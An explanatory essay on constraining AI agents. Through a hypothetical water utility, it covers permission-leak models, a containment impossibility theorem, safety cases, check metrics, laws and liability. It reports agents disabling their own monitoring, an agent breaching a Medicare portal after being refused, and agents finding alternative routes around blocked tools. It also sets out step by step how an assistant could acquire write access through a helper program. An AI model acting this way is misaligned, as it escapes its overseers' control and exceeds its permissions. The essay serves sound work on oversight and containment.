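An agent may also weaken a check it can reach. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent can do this without malice. If the utility's assistant can edit files on the computer that runs the payment program, it might remove the check while trying to fix a payment that keeps failing. The manager should run the payment program on a separate computer, under an account the assistant can't use.

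### Can a permission leak?

If permissions can change, an assistant that cannot alter a check today may be able to alter it later. To find out whether the assistant could ever edit the payee list, the manager must ask whether it has permission now, whether it could change who has permission, whether it could change who decides that, and so on. The reachable-set argument depends on the answers, because it holds only if no permitted action can enlarge the action set.

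In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked whether a computer could check this automatically. Their model records permissions in a table:

| | Payee list | Pump log |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | own | – |
| Technician | – | own |
| Assistant | – | – |

Commands change the table when certain conditions hold. One command might be:

```
grant_write(s, p, f)
if s owns f
then give p "write" on f
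```

A permission *leaks* if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell where it wasn't before. With this command alone, only the manager can give the assistant "write" on the payee list, so the list is safe if the manager never does so.

Now suppose the backup software adds a second command that lets anyone who can write to the pump log also write to the payee list, so they can restore both after a crash. The technician, who owns the log, lets the assistant write to it. The assistant then uses the second command and can edit the payee list without any action by the manager.

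A computer can find every such leak if the table has a fixed size. This table has six cells with two possible permissions in each, so there are at most 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, versions to check. But commands in real systems can also create accounts and files, which add rows and columns, so the number of possible tables has no limit. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every system of this kind, whether a permission will leak.

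Their proof shows that the table can simulate a computer. Each row represents one place in the computer's memory, and the permissions in that row represent the symbol stored there. Another permission marks the place where the computer is working. Commands carry out the steps of the calculation and add a row when it needs more memory. A final command leaks a permission if the calculation stops. Any method that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any program will stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can do that for all programs, a result known as the undecidability of the *halting problem*.

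This means that no single test works for every system, but the utility's permissions may still be safe, and it may be possible to prove it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that such a test does exist for systems where each command makes only one change to the table. That restriction is inconvenient because even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two changes.

### A permission system with simpler rules

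The *take-grant model*, which Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder analysed in 1977, makes the question much easier by fixing the rules in advance. It draws people, programs and files as points, and permissions as labelled arrows between them. There are four rules:

- *Take*: if A may take from B, A can acquire any permission that B has.
- *Grant*: if A may grant to B, A can give B any permission that A has.
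- *Create*: A can create a new point and have any permissions over it.
- *Remove*: A can give up permissions that it has.

If the assistant may take from the backup program, and the backup program can write to the payee list, the assistant can get that permission in one step. The reverse arrangement looks safer. Suppose a maintenance program can write to the payee list and may take from the assistant, but the assistant may not take anything from it. The permission can still leak:

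1. The assistant creates a helper program, with permission to take from it and grant to it.
2. The maintenance program takes from the assistant the permission to grant to the helper.
3. It grants the helper permission to write to the payee list.
4. The assistant takes that permission from the helper.

The maintenance program has to cooperate, which it might do because it is faulty or somebody has tricked it. The model assumes that everyone who could help will, which is appropriate for a safety check.

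When every point is a person or program that can act, the assistant can get a permission if and only if a chain of take and grant arrows connects it to something that has the permission. The arrows can point in either direction, as the example shows. A computer can look for a chain by following each arrow once, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the diagram. Files and other passive points complicate the test, but it still takes linear time.

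The restricted rules make this possible because a new point is connected only to its creator, so adding new points, however many, can't join two separate parts of the diagram. In Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's model, by contrast, a command can attach any condition to any change, and new rows can store the steps of an endless calculation.

However, the model can't express many useful rules, such as an expiry date or a requirement that two people approve, and it can't be used to estimate how likely a leak is. If the manager sometimes widens the assistant's permissions on request, the diagram needs a grant arrow from the manager to the assistant. The test will then correctly show that the manager's permissions can leak, but the result will be the same whether the manager is careful or careless.

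### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; later journal version 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that people can't contain a superintelligence at all. It defines a superintelligence as a machine that can run any program, takes in the state of the world, and acts on its results. The machine is *containable* if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act.

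That requires a test, Harm(*R*, *D*), that decides whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm people. The proof that no such test exists takes four steps:

1. Suppose that Harm always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, carries out a harmful act.
3. The new program harms people if, and only if, *T* stops.
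4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Since no method can do this for every program, Harm can't exist.

The proof is correct, but it is about arbitrary programs and doesn't rule out proofs about a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a theoretical computer with five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. When they wrote, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Mathematicians settled all of these cases in 2024, even though there is no general method for deciding whether a program stops. Yampolskiy, who argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, likewise accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully verifiable and safe.

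A limit on actions also avoids the theorem, but without restricting the program itself. The proof assumes that the program can perform at least one harmful operation. If the program can act only by displaying one of two answers that people have already found harmless, such as two possible days for flushing a water main, the answer to the harm test is always no, whatever the program calculates.

Even when a harmful operation exists, an enforcement point doesn't have to predict whether the program will ever request it. If the program in step 2 runs for a million years and then requests the harmful act, the enforcement point compares the request with its list and refuses it. Checking a request against a fixed list is decidable, however hard the request is to predict.

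The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires the strategy to allow everything harmless. A check that refuses any program it can't show to be safe will never allow harm, provided that it defines harm correctly. The theorem shows that such a check must sometimes refuse a harmless program. In the extreme case it refuses every program, which prevents harm but makes the system useless.

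Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that this won't work for a superintelligence because it would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and information about the whole world to help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

This is a good objection to restricting the program, but it doesn't affect the filter on the utility's pump, whose guarantee holds even if a general-purpose program makes the requests. They are right, though, that a fixed list of harmless actions won't end an epidemic. Nobody can list the effects of a new vaccine in advance, just as nobody can list those of the inventions that Alice builds for an AI, and this would be true even if the halting problem were solvable.

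### From a proof to a safety case

A mathematical proof covers only what its model includes. The pump filter's guarantee, for instance, does not rule out a technician disconnecting the gauge. Engineers in several industries therefore write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to AI systems that could cause catastrophes.

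One of their arguments, *isolation*, belongs to a broader group based on control measures. In these arguments, the developer states the restrictions and then shows that neither the system nor its users can get around them to cause an unacceptable outcome. The developer doesn't have to show that the system is incapable of harm or has good intentions. To be cautious, the developer assumes that the system or some of its users will use the best strategy available. A *red team*, a group that plays the attackers, looks for such strategies and tests whether the restrictions stop them.

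Clymer and colleagues divide the work into six steps, which would look like this at the utility:

1. Describe everything involved, including the model, the other software and the people, and where it will operate.
2. Replace "nothing terrible happens" with specific claims, such as "the tank does not overflow" and "no money goes to an unapproved account".
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as "only the manager can edit the supplier file".
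4. Divide the system into parts that are small enough to analyse.
5. Estimate the risk that each part causes an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. Look for outcomes that need several parts, such as the payroll leak.

The last step matters even for simple machinery. Suppose the pump filter and the float switch each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 1,000,000. But if both rely on one gauge that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing, the combined risk is at least 500 times higher than a safety case would estimate by multiplying the two figures.

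Isolation is attractive as a safety argument because much of the evidence already exists. An auditor can inspect cables, firewall rules and lists of accounts without understanding how the model works. The argument becomes less convincing as the system becomes more capable, because the red team has to be about as good as the system at finding strategies, and no human team could honestly claim to match a superintelligence. Clymer and colleagues rank three other arguments highest for practicality, strength and ability to cope with very powerful AI.

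The case is stronger for the pump because the filter's proof covers every series of requests. The red team can therefore concentrate on the proof's assumptions and on the people who maintain the equipment.

Clymer and colleagues also recommend reviewing the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Approval should last for a limited period, and auditors should withdraw it if new evidence undermines the safety case. At the utility, a new model or tool should prompt a review.

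### What to measure

Testing can't replace a proof, but it can find mistakes in the assumptions and show whether people can work with the limit. Surapani and colleagues suggest seven measures for checks on AI agents. The manager could apply them to payments as follows:

| Measure | What to record at the utility |
|---|---|
| Attacks prevented | The share of malicious emails that fail to cause a forbidden payment |
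| Wrongly refused actions | The share of legitimate payments that the check blocks |
| Coverage | Whether every route to the bank passes through a check |
| Resistance to adaptive attacks | Whether testers who know the rules, and can keep trying, get through |
| Delay | The typical and the longest time a check takes |
| Approval burden | How many requests reach a person each day |
| Effort | How long staff spend writing and updating the rules |

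The share of attacks a check blocks is meaningless without its rate of wrong refusals, since a program that refuses every payment prevents every attack. Even a low rate of wrong refusals adds up over a long task. If the check wrongly blocks 2 percent of calls, independently of one another, about a third of 20-call tasks will have at least one wrong refusal.

These refusals can also make the system less safe. The utility's staff may widen a rule that keeps blocking ordinary invoices, much as Claude Code's users wrote standing rules to avoid approval requests. Agents may look for another route, as they did in the ToolPrivBench tests when ordinary tools returned errors.

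To check whether the payment program controls every route to the bank, the manager can turn it off and ask the assistant to pay a small test invoice. If the money arrives, there is another route. The manager should also make the program crash during a payment, to see whether the request fails or goes through unchecked.

A test should continue after the first refusal, because an agent may keep trying. The agent in Australia turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get data from one agency. Testers should record everything the assistant tries after a blocked payment, including any emails that ask someone else to pay.

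## What laws require and what markets reward

The manager of the water utility has chosen every limit so far voluntarily. Lawmakers can make limits compulsory, but they first have to decide which systems a rule covers. A rule can apply to an effector, such as a connection to a stock exchange, to a use, such as screening job applicants, or to a capability, such as outperforming people at most tasks. It can also require a procedure, such as publishing a safety plan. Many laws define whom they cover by capability or use, and then require only procedures.

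Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, gives six requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover too much or too little, and should be precise, understandable, easy to apply with the information people usually have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. He finds that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" cover too much and are too vague. He suggests that regulations name the sources of risk instead, including a system's ability to interact physically with the world.

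A maximum pump speed is a precise rule, because an inspector can read the setting, but its coverage is poor, because it doesn't limit the assistant's advice. A rule about intelligence has broader coverage but is less precise.

### The EU's high-risk uses

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, regulates systems mainly according to their use. It classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or if it is part of certain products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The Act doesn't specify which actions the system may take.

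*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The regulation also moves machinery to a separate law, to which the European Commission must add AI requirements that apply by August 2028.

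The list of high-risk uses includes *safety components* used in supplying water. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Suppose the utility were in the EU and its vendor sold the assistant as a way to save electricity. The pump control would probably still qualify, because a fault could flood a street or leave the town without water. If an overflow pipe and a guaranteed minimum flow made every permitted pump speed harmless, the vendor could argue that a failure would endanger nobody. If that argument succeeded, the hard limit on speed would lighten the vendor's legal duties. But the definition doesn't specify whether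 a failure should be judged with or without such backups.

Paying invoices is not a listed use, even if the assistant can empty the bank account. General-purpose agents fit the list poorly because they have no fixed purpose.

One of the Act's newest rules applies to an output instead. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems made for this purpose and those that foreseeably produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Courts and regulators will have to decide which safeguards meet that standard.

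### Access in the EU's code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. The strictest apply to models with *systemic risk*, a category based on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Companies can follow the European Commission's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

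The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats access as a source of risk in its own right. It lists using tools and controlling physical systems as capabilities, and separately lists access to tools, computing power and critical infrastructure, along with the level of human oversight. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as an improvement on what companies were doing.

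Under the code, a new model counts as similar to an older one only if it has similar affordances as well as similar capabilities. A company that connects a familiar model to bank accounts may therefore be unable to rely on its earlier safety assessment.

But a model's capability decides whether these rules cover it, so access alone can't bring it under them. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. A weaker model that ran the pumps of a hundred towns would fall outside the chapter, though the rules on high-risk uses might apply. The code also sets no maximum for access. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable and has to justify its decision.

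### Nuclear launch

Governments have been most willing to rule out uses of AI, however capable the system, where nuclear weapons are involved. In Lima on 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's systems to verify compliance.

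In the United States, the defence authorization act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The act attaches no penalty to this policy. A 2023 bill would have banned federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

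Both texts restrict the last step but barely address the information that leads to it. An officer who turns a key because a screen displays an order has still taken a positive human action. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had believed the report and his superiors had launched, people would have made the decision based on a machine's error. An AI system that assesses warnings or recommends responses could have the same influence without being able to launch anything.

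The statements don't mention enforcement points, although these exist. Since the 1960s, many American nuclear weapons have had locks that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code. Such a lock works equally well against a rogue officer and a rogue AI, provided neither can get the code.

### A ban based on capability

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban some AI systems regardless of what they can access. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

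A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Some violations would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

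The first definition leaves a lot open, including which tasks count and whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Today's best models already outperform most people at many tasks, so a strict reading might ban systems that millions of people use. It would also ban a superintelligence that was physically isolated and had no output.

The second definition is harder to separate from access. A model may be able to plan a coup but have no means of carrying it out. Whether it has "sufficient capabilities" depends on whether a court considers the tools the model has now, those it could obtain, or any it might ever receive. These three readings, which correspond to Sharkey and colleagues' contextual, reachable and absolute capabilities, could lead to different verdicts on the same model.

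There is still a good argument for banning development, because a ban applies before anyone has to rely on limits that a superintelligence might get around. Its supporters have to accept a vague boundary and the loss of whatever good the banned systems would have done.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also bases its coverage on capability, but it requires procedures instead of banning anything. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and uses the same revenue threshold, but requires reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers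 in November 2026.

These laws are more precise than the proposed ban because computing power is easy to measure. But computing power is only a rough guide to a model's capability, and it doesn't show what the model can access. Neither state requires a developer to withhold any tool from a model. A developer could publish a plan that gave its agents broad internet access, and would then mainly have to follow that plan.

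California's incident reporting rules cover loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. As far as is known, the OpenAI agent that breached the Medicare portal injured nobody, so the rules would not have covered the breach.

Lawmakers also disagree about what loss of control means. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would count an AI system merely operating beyond its intended scope, so one payment to an unapproved supplier could qualify. Other definitions require a catastrophe, or that people have no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. They range from a "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, to human extinction.

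| Rule | What brings a system under it | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | A use | Procedures, including human oversight | Which actions to permit |
| EU ban on intimate images | An output | No such systems, or adequate safeguards | Which safeguards are adequate |
| EU code of practice | A capability | An assessment that includes access | How much access is too much |
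| US–China nuclear statement | A use | Human control of the decision | What counts as control, and the role of AI advice |
| US nuclear policy | A use | Human action to carry out a launch decision | What the person must understand or check |
| Proposed superintelligence ban | A capability | No development or deployment | How to measure the capability |
| California and New York laws | A capability, estimated from computing power | Published plans and incident reports | Which limits a plan must contain |
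| US market access rule | An effector | Caps on single orders and totals | The size of the caps |

The market access rule is the closest match to the limits the manager has been setting. It works because brokers control the route to the exchange, so the law can put the duty on them without defining intelligence or mentioning AI. Banks similarly control the route for payments, but nobody controls the route for an agent with a browser, which can reach thousands of services.

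### The growth of tools that act

The number of things an AI agent can act on has grown quickly. Stein counted about 4,888 public tools for agents in January 2025 and 177,436 by February 2026, a 36-fold increase. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Tools that change things grew from 27 to 65 percent of all downloads. Among tools from registered companies, their share grew even more, from 21 to 71 percent.

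Payment tools grew especially fast. The number of small programs that package tools for agents and can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 by February 2026. Finance had far more action tools than Stein would have predicted from how consequential its jobs are. Tools in other high-stakes fields were more limited. Medical tools, for example, typically processed images but did not authorize prescriptions.

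The trend is probably real, but the percentages are rough. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of 19,388 packages and counted each download as one use of every tool inside. A developer who installs a browser package with 20 action tools and uses one is therefore counted as using all 20. Software development accounts for about 90% of downloads, so the figures provide little information about hospitals or waterworks.

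Users are also giving agents more freedom. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust contributed to it, along with improvements in the models' abilities.

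However, businesses may be more cautious than individual programmers. Stein cites a survey of organizations that deploy agents, in which 68 percent restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

### What a limit costs

Companies give AI agents wider access mainly because it makes the agents more useful. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, with and without additional software tools. With the tools, most models completed more tasks and needed fewer steps.

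This is evidence that removing tools can make an agent worse, but not that safety and usefulness always conflict. The agents could already do most things through the screen, and the extra tools mostly made those things easier. A company might therefore lose little by replacing the screen with a few well-chosen functions, but the comparison didn't test this, because every agent in it kept the screen.

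Competition makes limits more expensive to keep. If one vendor's assistant asks before every payment and a rival's pays bills without asking, customers may choose the rival until something goes wrong. Serious accidents are rare, so the careful vendor could go out of business before one happens. A law that binds both vendors removes this disadvantage, unless customers can buy from a vendor the law doesn't cover.

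### Who pays for an accident

Accidents can give companies a reason to keep limits, but only to the extent that they pay for the damage. Let *V* be the yearly value of wider access, *p* the additional chance of an accident each year, *D* the damage it would do, and *s* the share of the damage that the company would bear. Ignoring other costs, the company gains by keeping the limit if

*s* × *p* × *D* > *V*.

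Limiting what an AI system can do is worthwhile for everyone together if the expected damage the limit prevents is greater than the value it gives up. Suppose letting the system run a utility's pumps at a wider range of speeds would save the utility £3,000 a year in electricity but add a 1 percent annual chance of a flood that does £1 million of damage. The expected damage is £10,000 a year, so the town is better off with the limit. But if the utility would pay for only 20 percent of the damage, its own expected cost is £2,000 a year, and removing the limit looks profitable. The utility has a financial reason to keep the limit only if it would pay for more than 30 percent of the damage.

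Liability law raises *s*. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information about fares from its website's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that its maker was careless. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a utility whose assistant paid the wrong account.

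Liability also depends on records. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, demonstrably within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three conditions. Without such records, the vendor, the utility and the maker of the payment tool can each blame the others. A company can also go bankrupt before it pays for a very large accident, which reduces its incentive to prevent one.

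Insurance can turn the risk of a rare disaster into a regular cost. If an insurer charged the utility £10,000 a year more for the wider range of speeds, the manager would keep the limit. But so far, some insurers have responded to AI by declining to cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion makes the customer bear more of the loss, but it doesn't reward any particular precaution.

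Regulators can reward precautions directly by making wider access conditional on evidence, as Utah did with Nolla's prescriptions and California did with Waymo's return to the freeways. Insurers find this harder, because new models arrive too often for past claims to be a good guide to how likely an accident is. A hard limit at least caps the possible loss. If the bank enforces a £30,000 limit on the assistant's total payments, an insurer can cover wrong payments without knowing how often the assistant will make them.
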